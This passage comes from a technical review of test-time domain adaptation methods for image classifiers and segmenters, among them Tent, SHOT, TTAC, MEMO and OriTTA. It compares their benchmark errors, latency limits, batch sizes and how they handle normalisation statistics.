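By default, Tent predicts before it updates. Test-time training updates first, and *Test-Time Domain Adaptation by Learning Domain-Aware Batch Normalization* (Wu, Chi and colleagues, 2023) describes that order as the usual one in test-time adaptation. Both orders satisfy the causal condition, but updating first makes the user wait longer. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed Tent on batches of 64 images in *Tempora*, a framework for testing adaptation under time limits. Its predictions were ready after 41 ms, and the gradient step took another 56 ms. Updating first and then running the batch through the network again would delay the predictions to nearly 140 ms.

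A system may delay its answer to each input until $k$ more batches have arrived, so that their updates can improve the prediction. Any $k$ above zero breaks the causal condition. The delay may still be acceptable to a user who reads the results the next morning, but a paper that reports such a result should state $k$. A method can also queue inputs without delaying its answers, by predicting at once and keeping each input only for later updates.

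The Tent experiments compare online and offline adaptation directly. On ImageNet-C, averaged over severities, Wang and colleagues report an error of 44.0% online and 42.3% offline. The model predicts an image after about half of the updates, on average, in the online setting, and after all of them, including an update on the image itself, in the offline setting. Offline adaptation's advantage of 1.7 points is small compared with the 5.9 points by which online Tent improves on test-time normalisation alone.

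More passes had a similarly modest effect on digits. Going from one epoch to ten lowered Tent's offline error from 10.0% to 8.2% on the shift from SVHN to MNIST and from 16.3% to 14.4% on SVHN to USPS. On SVHN to MNIST-M, where Tent had barely helped, error fell only from 37.0% to 36.8%.

### SHOT and its use of the whole set

Tent needs only one batch at a time, but SHOT is designed for a target set that is available in full. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, introduced the method, which freezes the source classifier $h$ and retrains only the feature extractor $g$. The frozen classifier encodes where the source features of each class lay. If the new target features come to resemble the source features, $h$ should give confident answers spread over all the classes, and the first part of the loss asks for exactly that:

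$$L_{IM}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)-H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

Here $p_i$ are the class probabilities for input $x_i$, $H$ is the entropy and $n$ is the size of the target set. The first term is Tent's loss, and the second rewards varied predictions. Together they are known as information maximisation.

With two classes, if the model confidently puts every input in the first class, both terms are zero and so is the loss. If it confidently puts half the inputs in each class, the loss is −0.69. So this loss, unlike Tent's, is not minimised by putting everything in one class. However, this relies on the assumption that the classes are about equally common. When 90% of the inputs really belong to one class, confident and correct predictions give a loss of only −0.33, and moving some of those inputs to the wrong class would lower it.

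Information maximisation can still assign a cluster of inputs to the wrong class. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an input from the second class has output (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and entropy minimisation may push it towards the first class. SHOT therefore also uses pseudo-labels based on each input's position among all the target features.

1. Run the whole target set through the current model and compute a centroid for each class $k$, weighting each feature vector by the probability of that class: $c_k=\sum_i p_{ik}\,g(x_i)\,/\sum_i p_{ik}$.
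2. Give each input the label of the nearest centroid, measured by cosine distance.
3. Recompute the centroids from these labels and assign the labels once more.
4. Train $g$ for an epoch on $L_{IM}$ plus a weighted cross-entropy loss on the pseudo-labels. Return to step 1, for at most 15 epochs.

Each centroid is a sum over all $n$ inputs, so computing it requires the whole set. Refreshing the labels every epoch also requires keeping those inputs. The diversity term $H(\bar p)$ uses a mean over the whole set, which a batch can only estimate, and a batch of 64 images from 65 classes must leave out at least one class. The entropy term is an average of separate terms for each input, so any batch is enough to compute it. The frozen classifier requires no target data.

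The accuracies below come from an ablation that measures how much each part contributes. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles. In VisDA-C, the model adapts from computer renderings to photographs.

| Training loss | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Entropy alone | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Entropy and diversity | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Both, with the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels | 70.3% | 82.9% |
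| Both, with centroid pseudo-labels | 71.8% | 82.9% |

In SHOT, minimizing entropy alone made the model worse on Office-Home, and adding the diversity term gained 15 points. Centroid labels then added 1.3 points on Office-Home but did no better than ordinary pseudo-labels on VisDA-C. Centroid labelling, the step that most clearly requires the whole test set, therefore accounts for little of SHOT's gain, which is encouraging for running it on a stream.

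### TTAC and the meaning of "one pass"

Su and colleagues designed TTAC, short for test-time anchored clustering, to work on a stream from the start. It models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution and pulls the target distribution towards the one saved from the source:

$$L=\sum_k D_{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu_{s,k},\Sigma_{s,k})\,\|\,\mathcal N(\mu_{t,k},\Sigma_{t,k})\big)$$

The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two Gaussians coincide. Only inputs with confident and stable pseudo-labels enter the class estimates. A second loss of the same form aligns the features of all classes taken together, so inputs with unreliable pseudo-labels still contribute.

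SHOT computes its centroids from the full set, whereas TTAC updates running estimates as batches arrive. For the overall mean, the rule is

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu+a\sum_{x\in B_t}\big(g(x)-\mu\big),\qquad a=\frac{1}{\min(N,N_{\text{clip}})}$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs so far. At first this gives the plain average of everything received. Once $N$ passes the limit $N_{\text{clip}}$, 1,280 on the CIFAR sets, $a$ stops shrinking and new batches keep their influence. The estimate uses no future input.

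TTAC classifies each input immediately, then stores it in a queue of the latest 4,096. After each new batch of 256 on CIFAR-10-C, it trains on the entire queue four times. An image stays in the queue for 16 batches, so it can be used in 64 updates. Su's group calls this "one-pass" adaptation because the predictions satisfy the causal condition. The surveys define an online method more strictly, as one that processes the data only once, so TTAC would not qualify as online under their definition.

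The group gave the competing methods the same queue, but not all of them benefited. On CIFAR-10 images with the snow corruption, the queue with four rounds of training lowered TTAC's error from 11.91% to 9.96% and SHOT's from 15.18% to 13.75%, but raised Tent's from 13.48% to 13.87%. The queue also increased TTAC's time per image from 0.0083 to 0.1524 seconds, compared with 0.0030 seconds for a model that only makes predictions.

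### The four protocols

Su and colleagues sort methods into four protocols by whether they may alter the source training and whether their predictions must satisfy the causal condition. The table shows mean error on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with a ResNet-50. TTT++ is a version of test-time training that adds a contrastive task during training and aligns feature statistics afterwards.

| Method | Training unaltered, one pass | Training altered, one pass | Training unaltered, several passes | Training altered, several passes |
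|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time normalisation | 15.49% | – | 15.70% | – |
| Tent | 14.27% | – | 12.60% | – |
| SHOT | 13.95% | – | 14.70% | – |
| TTT++ | 13.69% | 13.00% | – | 9.80% |
| TTAC | 10.94% | 10.69% | 9.42% | 8.52% |
| Test-time training | – | – | – | 14.30% |

The unadapted model had an error of 29.15%, so one pass gave most of the improvement. Several passes lowered TTAC's error by another 1.5 points, while changing the training lowered its one-pass error by only 0.25 points. Ranking methods without regard to protocol would be misleading here, because Tent with several passes beats SHOT with one, but SHOT is slightly better when both have one.

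Unusually, SHOT's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 13.95% to 14.70% when it could make several passes over the test set. Its error fell from 39.10% to 38.10% on CIFAR-100-C and from 19.71% to 15.99% on ModelNet40-C, a set of corrupted 3D point clouds. The extra passes may not have caused the rise on CIFAR-10-C. All ten several-pass figures for competing methods on the two CIFAR sets end in a zero, while nearly all the other figures use both decimals. This suggests that Su's group took those ten from an earlier paper, as it says it did for the competing methods on VisDA-C. If so, the two SHOT runs may also differ in their source model and tuning. Yu and colleagues ran ten-pass variants in a separate benchmark.

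TTAC's own runs on VisDA-C are a safer comparison, and they show larger effects than the corrupted images did:

| TTAC protocol | Error on VisDA-C |
|---|---|
| Training unaltered, one pass | 36.71% |
| Training altered, one pass | 24.01% |
| Training altered, several passes | 17.38% |

On this shift, altering the training lowered the error by 12.7 points, and further passes lowered it by 6.6. The unadapted model had an error of 65.19%, so a single pass still brought most of the improvement, as on CIFAR-10-C. But altering the training and making further passes each lowered the error by many more points than they did there. This is probably because computer renderings and photographs differ by more than simple changes to feature statistics, so the feature extractor needs more training to separate the classes.

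In the table of protocols, Su and colleagues also put the original test-time training under "several passes", even though they describe it as making its predictions instantly. This is hard to defend, because the gradient steps before each prediction use only the current image and, in the online version, earlier ones, so no later input can change the answer. By their own definition, the method belongs under "training altered, one pass".

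The group may have counted repeated gradient steps as passes, but it classes TTAC as one-pass even though TTAC trains on its queue repeatedly. Moving test-time training to the right column would not improve its rank on CIFAR-10-C, where TTAC (10.69%) and TTT++ (13.00%) both have lower errors, but it would correct the claim that test-time training needs what the group calls a "strong" assumption. A camera that must answer immediately can run test-time training if its developer prepared the model and the hardware is fast enough.

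### Adapting once and then freezing

Another option, between a single pass and the whole test set, is to adapt the model on a few unlabelled target inputs, then freeze it and use it for everything that follows. Wu and colleagues propose this for wildlife cameras. After installing a camera in a new place, an operator could collect a handful of images and adapt the model once, with no further computation needed for adaptation.

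MABN updates only the scales and shifts of the batch-normalisation layers. It keeps the source means and variances because statistics estimated from a few images are unreliable. Its self-supervised loss requires an extra branch in training. A second training stage simulates this adaptation. It adapts the scales and shifts on a few unlabelled images from one source domain, measures the loss on other, labelled images from that domain, and adjusts the starting values so that the next adaptation works better.

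On iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs, Wu and colleagues raised accuracy from 74.69% to 78.40% by adapting on 12 images per camera. Accuracy fell to 72.39% when each camera was given the scales and shifts fitted to another camera, which is good evidence that the model learned something specific to the location from the 12 images. When the method also re-estimated the means and variances, accuracy was 75.86%. An ordinarily trained model scored 68.7%, so about 6 of the 9.7 points gained over it came from the altered training and less than 4 from the adaptation.

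The experiment also differs from the proposed use in how the 12 images are chosen. Wu's group drew them at random from all the camera's images, whereas a new camera would have to use its first 12, which might all show the same deer at the same hour. Random selection also means that some test images were recorded before the ones used for adaptation, which breaks the causal condition. An operator who waits for 12 images before making any predictions would satisfy that condition, but might get lower accuracy than the published figure.

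Freezing an adapted model can fail badly if the method was not designed for it. In one of the *Tempora* experiments, each method could spend one second of extra computing time on adaptation per corruption of ImageNet-C and then had to use a frozen model. Tent reached this limit after about 2% of the batches. Its accuracy was 32.1% while it adapted and 0.1% afterwards, which is chance level with 1,000 classes. Four other gradient-based methods also fell to 0.1%.

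SHOT-IM, the version of SHOT without pseudo-labels, still had an accuracy of 32.2% after freezing. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to its normalisation statistics. SHOT-IM keeps the source's running averages, while the failing methods froze with averages gathered from too few batches. If they are right, the learned scales and shifts did not cause the failures, and Tent might not have failed if it had kept normalising each batch with that batch's own statistics. Wu's decision to keep the source means and variances then seems sensible.

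### When the stream does not wait

The causal condition restricts which inputs a prediction may use, but not how long the prediction may take. In most experiments, the next batch arrives only when the method has finished with the last. In *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, Alfarra and colleagues tested 15 methods published between 2017 and 2023 on a stream that does not wait for the method to finish. They call the usual experiment "offline", though it may satisfy the causal condition and be unrealistic only because the stream waits.

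In this test, batches arrive as fast as the unadapted model can process them. A method that takes $r$ times as long as the unadapted model, with $r$ rounded up to a whole number, can adapt to only one batch in $r$. Tent adapted to one batch in three, and TTAC without its queue to one in twelve. The model predicts the batches in between using its most recently adapted weights. The table gives mean error on ImageNet-C at the worst severity, with the model reset for each corruption.

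| Method | Stream waits | Stream keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| AdaBN | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| TTAC without a queue | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |

SAR, a variant of Tent that discards inputs with noisy gradients, beats SHOT by 3.7 points when the stream waits for each method to adapt, but loses to SHOT by 4.3 points when the stream doesn't wait. DDA cleans each image with a diffusion model, which is so slow that nearly every image in the timed stream goes through without adaptation. SHOT does slightly better with fewer updates, so the updates it missed had not been helping. EATA ranks first in both settings. The paper also states that BN, which blends source and test statistics, beats SAR by 1.7 points on the timed stream, but its own table lists a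 higher error for BN (66.7%) than for SAR (63.4%).

Sreeram and colleagues object that this design is too lenient on slow methods, because a spare copy of the model always supplies an answer without penalty. *Tempora* uses one model and counts any batch the model misses as wrong. When batches arrive every 39.9 ms and Tent needs 97.1 ms for each, Tent processes 41.2% of them. Its accuracy on those is 40.3%, so its score is $0.412\times 40.3\%\approx 16.6\%$. The unadapted model scores 18.2%, and AdaBN, which needs no gradients, scores 30.8%.

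A second *Tempora* test answers every batch but discounts late answers. If an unadapted model takes $\lambda$ and the adapted one keeps the user waiting for $d$ longer, accuracy is multiplied by

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+d/(T-\lambda)}$$

so an answer loses half its value when the total wait reaches $T$. The user sends a new batch as soon as the last answer arrives. Predicting before updating therefore does not spare the user the delay, because the next batch has to wait for the update to finish. With $T=50$ ms, Tent's delay of about 57 ms gives $\kappa\approx0.15$ and cuts its accuracy of 42.9% to a score of 6.5%. The remaining test is the limited computing budget described above.

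These tests changed the rankings a great deal. Sreeram and colleagues ran nine methods under 16 time limits on each of the 15 corruptions, for a total of 240 cases. CMF, a gradient-based method from 2024, had the highest accuracy on ten of the corruptions without a time limit, but came first in only 29 of the 240 timed cases and did worse than no adaptation in 79. ETA, which is EATA without its penalty, came first in none of the untimed comparisons but in 103 of the timed ones. The average rank correlation between timed and untimed results was −0.19 when batches arrived at the model's full speed, and 0.97 when the time between batches was four times as long. An operator with plenty of spare computing time can therefore use the ordinary published rankings, at least as far as speed is concerned.

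The two studies disagree most sharply about fast streams. Alfarra's group found that EATA has 12.9 points less error than AdaBN. In *Tempora*, ETA is 12.1 points less accurate than AdaBN at full load. Differences in hardware and ETA's lack of EATA's penalty may explain a little of this, but the main reason is surely how the studies treat missed batches. ETA served only 41% of batches, and no plausible accuracy on those could make up for the ones it missed.

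Whether a missed batch should count as wrong depends on the deployment. Su's group suggests running TTAC on two devices, one to answer and one to update, which is close to Alfarra's test. A small battery-powered device probably has to do both jobs on one processor, as in *Tempora*. Even then, missing a batch of video frames may matter little if the next batch shows the same scene. Speeds also depend on the machine. *Tempora*'s main results come from one graphics card and one random seed, and the pattern of winners differed on a Raspberry Pi 5 because gradient-based methods run less efficiently on its processor.

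## Batches or single inputs

Most of the experiments so far gave the model images in batches, but many deployed systems receive one input at a time. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of adaptation to changing streams, gives 200 images as a common batch size on the CIFAR sets and calls relying on batch size at test time unrealistic. A method that adapts to one image has less data for estimating normalisation statistics and no other predictions that could correct a doubtful one.

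### Statistics from a few inputs

If the activations in a channel have variance $\sigma^2$ and the $n$ inputs in a batch are independent, the batch mean has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. The typical error is an eighth of a standard deviation with 64 inputs and a whole standard deviation with one.

Some layers produce a single number per channel, with no spatial positions. If such a layer receives one input, the batch mean equals the activation and the variance is zero, so batch normalisation outputs $\gamma\cdot 0/\sqrt{\epsilon}+\beta=\beta$ whatever the input. Two inputs are little better because, ignoring $\epsilon$, the larger activation always becomes $\beta+\gamma$ and the smaller $\beta-\gamma$, however far apart they were.

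Convolutional layers have an activation at every position in the image, and batch normalisation averages over positions as well as inputs. In a ResNet-50 with 224-pixel images, the first normalisation layer has 12,544 positions per channel and the last has 49. However, positions in one image are correlated because they show the same scene in the same light. If their average correlation is $r$, then $m$ positions are worth only

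$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent values for estimating the mean. With $r=0.5$, 49 positions are worth about two independent values, and even 12,544 positions are worth no more than that.

A mean is most sensitive to class content when it is computed from a single image. Normalising a close-up of a dog by its own mean removes much of the signal that later layers need. When Khurana and colleagues took the statistics from one image alone in *SITA* (2021), accuracy fell from 61.4% to 55.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 20.5% to 0.3% on ImageNet-C.

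### Mixing source and test statistics

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, avoid this failure by keeping part of the source statistics:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\mu_S+\frac{n}{N+n}\hat\mu_T,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N}{N+n}\sigma_S^2+\frac{n}{N+n}\hat\sigma_T^2$$

Here $\hat\mu_T$ and $\hat\sigma_T^2$ come from the $n$ test inputs. The rule weights the source statistics as if they came from $N$ further inputs. With $N=0$ the rule is ordinary test-time normalisation, and as $N$ grows it approaches the unadapted model.

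If the true mean has moved by $\delta$ standard deviations, the expected squared error of the mixed mean, in units of the target variance, is

$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2\delta^2+\frac{n}{(N+n)^2}$$

The first term is the part of the shift that remains uncorrected, and the second is the error from estimating the mean with only $n$ inputs. The bound that Schneider's group derived contains both terms, along with terms for the error in the standard deviation.

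For a shift of two standard deviations, the unadapted model has a squared error of 4. The table shows what the rule achieves.

| Test inputs | Share of the shift closed, $N=16$ | Squared error, $N=16$ | Squared error, $N=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3.55 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 33% | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 80% | 0.17 | 0.02 |

One input closes only 1/17 of the shift when $N=16$, so it barely reduces the error. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives an optimal $N$ of $1/\delta^2$, which is 0.25 for this shift and reaches 16 only when the shift is a quarter of a standard deviation. Because the optimum is above zero, the source statistics still help, although the last column seems to support discarding them.

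However, the formula leaves out an important drawback of a low $N$. With one input, the error in the estimated mean comes from the same image that the layer then normalises. Subtracting that mean removes the information that distinguishes the image from others, which is why $N=0$ failed so badly in the *SITA* experiments. With $N=16$, the layer removes only 1/17 of this information.

Even this small correction reduced error in the 2020 experiments. Schneider and colleagues report mean corruption error (mCE), which is a model's error on each corruption divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averaged over the corruptions. With one image and $N=16$, the mCE of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 71.4. With $N=0$, adaptation required about eight images to improve on the unadapted model. With all 50,000 images, mCE fell to 62.2.

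Batches of eight with a tuned $N$ gave most of the benefit, raising accuracy from 39.2% to 48.6%. Using the whole set raised it to 50.7%. Schneider's group recommends an $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches smaller than 32.

The rule only helps if the saved statistics are wrong for the test inputs. On a larger network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, changing the statistics raised the mean corruption error (mCE) from 45.7 to 47.3, even with plenty of test images.

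Khurana's group later improved the single-image estimate with AugBN, which computes statistics from augmented copies of the image, made by operations such as cropping or changing the colours. On CIFAR-10-C, AugBN raised accuracy to 71.8%, from 65.1% with the earlier mixing method. On ImageNet-C the gain was much smaller, from 24.5% to 25.0%.

### Why one prediction is a poor check on itself

With two classes, entropy minimisation can change an answer only through the weights that inputs share. Let $z_i$ be the score for input $i$ and $p_i$ the corresponding probability. A small gradient step on the average entropy of a batch changes the score by about

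$$\Delta z_i\approx\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j\,p_j(1-p_j)\,\langle\nabla_\theta z_i,\nabla_\theta z_j\rangle$$

When a batch has only one input, only that input's own term remains, and it has the same sign as $z$. In a larger batch, the terms from the other inputs can outweigh it.

For example, suppose a batch contains a doubtful image with a score of 0.2 and a clearer one with a score of −2. If both affect the shared weights in the same way, the clearer image pulls about four times as strongly, and the prediction for the doubtful image may switch to the clearer image's class. This is useful if the two images really belong to the same class and harmful if they don't.

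With more than two classes, a step on one image can change the order of the scores, but in practice the gain is small. In *MEMO*, Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021) ran Tent on one image at a time, restoring the weights after each image and using the mixing rule for the statistics. This gave a ResNet-50 an mCE of 70.4 on ImageNet-C, compared with 71.4 for the mixing rule alone.

### MEMO

Zhang's group designed MEMO (marginal entropy minimization with one test point) to get more information from a single image.

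1. Make $B$ augmented copies $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_B$ of the test image. The standard setting for a ResNet-50 is 64 copies.
2. Run the copies through the model and average the predicted class probabilities, $\bar p=\frac{1}{B}\sum_i p_\theta(y|\tilde x_i)$.
3. Compute the entropy $H(\bar p)$ of this average and take one gradient step to lower it, changing all the weights.
4. Predict the class of the original image with the new weights.
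5. Restore the source weights before the next image.

Averaging the outputs before computing the entropy lets the copies influence one another. Suppose three copies have outputs (0.6, 0.4), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.3, 0.7), so lowering its entropy pushes all three towards the second class. Lowering each entropy separately would push the first copy further towards the first class.

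AugMix makes the copies by combining simple random changes to an image, leaving out operations that resemble the benchmark corruptions. If a network has batch normalisation, MEMO usually also applies Schneider's rule with $N=16$. Zhang's group chose the learning rate and other settings using four corruptions outside the main 15.

The results below, from 2021, are for a ResNet-50 and for RVT, a small vision transformer designed to be robust. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes. Lower numbers are better in every column.

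| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C (mCE) | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R (error) | RVT, ImageNet-C (mCE) | RVT, ImageNet-R (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 | 63.9% | 49.4 | 52.3% |
| Averaging the copies' predictions | 77.9 | 61.3% | 53.0 | 49.0% |
| Mixing rule, one image | 71.4 | 61.1% | 48.0 | 51.1% |
| Tent, one image, then reset | 70.4 | 60.0% | 47.9 | 50.9% |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8% | 40.6 | 43.8% |
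| Mixing rule, batches of 256 | 61.6 | 59.7% | 44.3 | 51.0% |
| Tent, batches of 64, weights kept | 54.4 | 57.7% | 46.8 | 50.7% |

On the ResNet-50, MEMO did only slightly better than single-image Tent on ImageNet-C and much worse than the methods that used batches. On RVT, it had the lowest error in both columns, even though other methods had far more images to learn from. A batch method that beats a single-image method on one network may therefore not beat it on a different kind of network.

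Adapting on batches also helped little or did harm on ImageNet-A, whose natural photographs are difficult to classify and share no common corruption for a method to estimate. RVT's error rose from 73.9% to 82.1% with Tent on batches of 64, but fell to 69.8% with MEMO. Simply averaging the predictions on augmented copies gave a slightly lower error of 68.9%.

The ablations suggest that the average in step 2 may not matter much. On RVT, replacing $H(\bar p)$ with the average of the copies' separate entropies raised the ImageNet-C result from 40.6 to 41.2, so most of the gain remained even though this loss does not encourage the copies' predictions to agree. On CIFAR-10-C, most of the benefit came from using several versions of the image. The unadapted network in this study had an error of 22.5%, averaging the predictions without updating the weights gave 19.9%, and MEMO gave 19.6%.

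The choice of augmentation made a modest difference. With ordinary crops and flips instead of AugMix, error on CIFAR-10-C was 20.2%.

MEMO is slow, taking 0.97 seconds per image with 64 copies on the hardware Zhang and colleagues used, compared with 0.025 seconds for the mixing rule. At that speed, processing one corrupted version of the ImageNet validation set takes about 13.5 hours. Using four copies reduced the time to 0.10 seconds per image and kept a significant part of the gain on ImageNet-R. Much of the time went into making the copies one after another, so making them in parallel could speed up the method.

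### Networks that normalise each input separately

Like group normalisation, the layer normalisation in most transformers works within each input. A single image therefore causes neither of them any special difficulty.

This independence doesn't make a network fully robust. In Schneider's experiments, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4 on ImageNet-C without adaptation (lower is better). The ordinary batch-normalised network had an mCE of 76.7 without adaptation, 71.4 after adapting to one image and 62.2 after adapting to many, so group normalisation gives up the large improvement that a batch can provide.

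Recent results on single inputs are better than the early ones, though the gains vary. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) describes a method that raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.83% without adaptation to 43.53% with one image per batch and 43.59% with 64. Batch size hardly affected accuracy, but the gain was less than two points.

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, developed a method called OriTTA that takes its targets from the source classifier instead of from a batch. A linear classifier has a row of weights $w_c$ for each class. OriTTA subtracts the average row $\bar w$ to get a direction for each class, then places an ideal point along it:

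$$v_c=\frac{w_c-\bar w}{\|w_c-\bar w\|},\qquad \mu_c=\omega+s\,v_c$$

The starting point $\omega$ is a place in feature space where the class scores are close together. The distance $s$ reflects how far typical class features lie from $\omega$. OriTTA finds $\omega$ and $s$ without source data, using the classifier and one synthetic image per class. It creates each image by adjusting random pixels until the source model strongly predicts that class.

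When a test image arrives, the method predicts its class and checks whether its features lie near that class's ideal point. After a short warm-up, only about the closest fifth of the eligible images for each class pass this check. The method then takes a gradient step that moves the features towards the class direction and limits their distance from $\omega$. This step changes only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. A confident but wrong prediction can still pass the check, but the model's errors cannot move the ideal points.

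Hwang and colleagues compared this method with several entropy-based ones on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Every method updated the network's weights after each image and kept the updated weights until the next corruption. The table gives accuracy on two networks and the total running time on the first.

| Method | ResNet-50, group normalisation | ViT-B/16, layer normalisation | Time on ResNet-50 |
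|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 51.0% | 2.8 hours |
| SAR | 35.9% | 57.8% | 12.0 hours |
| EATA without its penalty | 38.2% | 62.2% | 4.5 hours |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 62.9% | 3.5 hours |
| SaTeen | 45.2% | 64.7% | 7.0 hours |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 65.0% | 6.0 hours |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 65.6% | 5.4 hours |

OriTTA led by 2.7 points on the ResNet-50 but by only 0.6 on the transformer, where most methods worked well. Without adaptation, the ResNet-50 needed 1.3 hours for the same 750,000 images. OriTTA's time works out to about 26 milliseconds per image, while MEMO, which also adapts to single images, took about a second per image on older hardware.

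Some of these methods were unreliable in ways the averages don't show. Hwang's group repeated the fog experiment on the ResNet-50 with 100 random seeds. DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen fell below 5% accuracy in 66, 33 and 62 of the runs, while OriTTA never did. Researchers who publish a single run could easily miss such failures.

Larger batches did not reliably help on this network. Raising the batch size from 1 to 64 changed OriTTA's accuracy by less than a point and helped DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen little, but EATA gained about six points. All the methods used learning rates scaled to the batch size, which matters because a batch size of 1 results in 64 times as many updates as a batch size of 64.

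In a study by Hwang's group, CoTTA, a common method for adapting to changing data streams, fell to chance accuracy on all four networks when it adapted to one image at a time. The group used CoTTA's published settings, so the failure may partly reflect a learning rate chosen for larger batches.

These results are limited because the researchers chose OriTTA's constants on the same ResNet-50 that appears in the table, and tested only synthetic corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, with a batch-normalised network, OriTTA reached 73.4% accuracy at the highest severity. Test-time normalisation alone had reached 82.7% in the Tent experiments, which used batches and a different network. Batches still seem to help batch-normalised networks considerably.

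### When one input contains many predictions

The number of inputs is harder to define in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. The model can make two million predictions for one street photograph, all using the same weights. Clear pixels can therefore influence ambiguous ones, much as clear images do in a batch.

The *SITA* experiments suggest that these extra predictions provide useful statistics. *SITA* adapts a model from computer-game scenes to photographs of real streets and measures mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Taking statistics from one image alone lowered mIoU only from 37.6 to 36.7, while the same procedure had removed almost all accuracy on ImageNet-C. A street scene usually contains many classes, so its statistics probably depend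 less on any one subject. AugBN raised mIoU to 42.8, but single-image Tent left it at 37.6.

Pixels in one image are still poor substitutes for independent images because they share a camera, a scene and often an object. Large classes such as road can also dominate the loss. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation for Segmentation* (Janouskova, Shor and colleagues, 2023) adapts the model to each image separately, then restores the weights. Pseudo-labels with cross-entropy improved results by 1.7% and 2.16% on two corrupted validation sets. A loss based on intersection over union, which copes better with unequal class sizes, improved them by 3.51% and 3.28%. The best method and settings varied with the kind of shift.

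In medical imaging, knowledge of anatomy can provide a check that would otherwise come from a batch. *Test-Time Adaptation with Shape Moments for Image Segmentation* (2022) combines entropy minimisation with expected class proportions and constraints on the organ's shape. A model that confidently labels the whole scan as background would violate those constraints. The method adapts to one subject at a time, and the paper reports better results than several methods that train on a larger target set. The method relies on the patient's anatomy being reasonably typical.

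Augmentation is less dependable for segmentation than for classification. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (2024) found that existing augmentation-based methods were sensitive to the choice of augmentation and performed poorly. The method in *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* (2025) instead learns from patches of one medical image. According to the paper, batch-normalisation statistics estimated from those patches can harm performance, and source statistics may be better if the training data were diverse. Cutting an image into patches puts more items in each step but adds no information about other patients or scanners.

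A video clip or a spoken utterance also contains many frames. If the system gives one label to the whole clip, the clip can reasonably count as one input and the frames as positions within it. If the system must label each frame as it arrives, the frames are separate inputs, and using the thirtieth frame to label the first breaks the causal condition. In either case, similar frames add little information for estimating a mean. Under the formula for correlated positions, 30 frames with an average correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent frames.

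A system with a buffer of past inputs can receive images one at a time but use the latest 64 in each update. The settings here depend on how many images each update uses, so this is not single-sample adaptation. OriTTA is a borderline case because it keeps one image per class and adds up to 20 of them to every thirtieth update. Removing this step lowered its ImageNet-C accuracy by only 0.8 points when images arrived grouped by class, so it still worked well there with single-image updates.

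A system can also accumulate statistics without storing images. For example, MixNorm estimates statistics for each new image and refines them with a moving average from earlier ones. The simplest running mean is updated by $\mu\leftarrow(1-\rho)\mu+\rho x$. After many independent inputs from a steady distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, its expected squared error is $\sigma^2\rho/(2-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.05$, this is as accurate as the mean of a batch of 39, although each update uses only one input. However, when the distribution changes, the average still reflects the earlier one for a while, and each prediction depends on past inputs.

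A method can also estimate normalisation statistics from images other than the ones it is classifying. *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) estimates them from an initial preview of target data and keeps them fixed during evaluation. Its main protocol does not allow normalisation to use the evaluation batch, so the prediction for an image is the same whether it arrives alone or with 63 others. The system still needs several images before it starts.

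### Input count and resetting

Input count and resetting are separate choices, which gives four combinations.

| Inputs in an update | Weights restored afterwards | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|
| One | MEMO; standard test-time training | Online test-time training; Tent in Hwang's experiments |
| A batch | Tent with a reset after each batch | Tent by default |

Zhang's ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-C allow a rough comparison between enlarging the batch and keeping the weights between updates. When the model was reset after each update, going from one image to 64 lowered Tent's mCE from 70.4 to 64.7. Keeping the weights between batches of 64 made a larger difference, lowering it further to 54.4. The first comparison is not exact, because single-image Tent used mixed statistics and the batch version used only test statistics.

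The remaining combination, adapting to one image at a time and keeping the updated weights, does not reliably give the same accumulated benefit. Zhang's group found in early trials that MEMO tended to predict the same class for every image when it kept its weights. In Hwang's experiments, Tent reached only 1.5% accuracy on fog with the group-normalised ResNet-50.

The label "episodic" does not reliably identify the column. In Zhang's paper it means a reset after every update, but Hwang's group uses it for a reset after each corruption, by which point the model has adapted to 50,000 ImageNet images one by one.

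## The order and mixture of the stream

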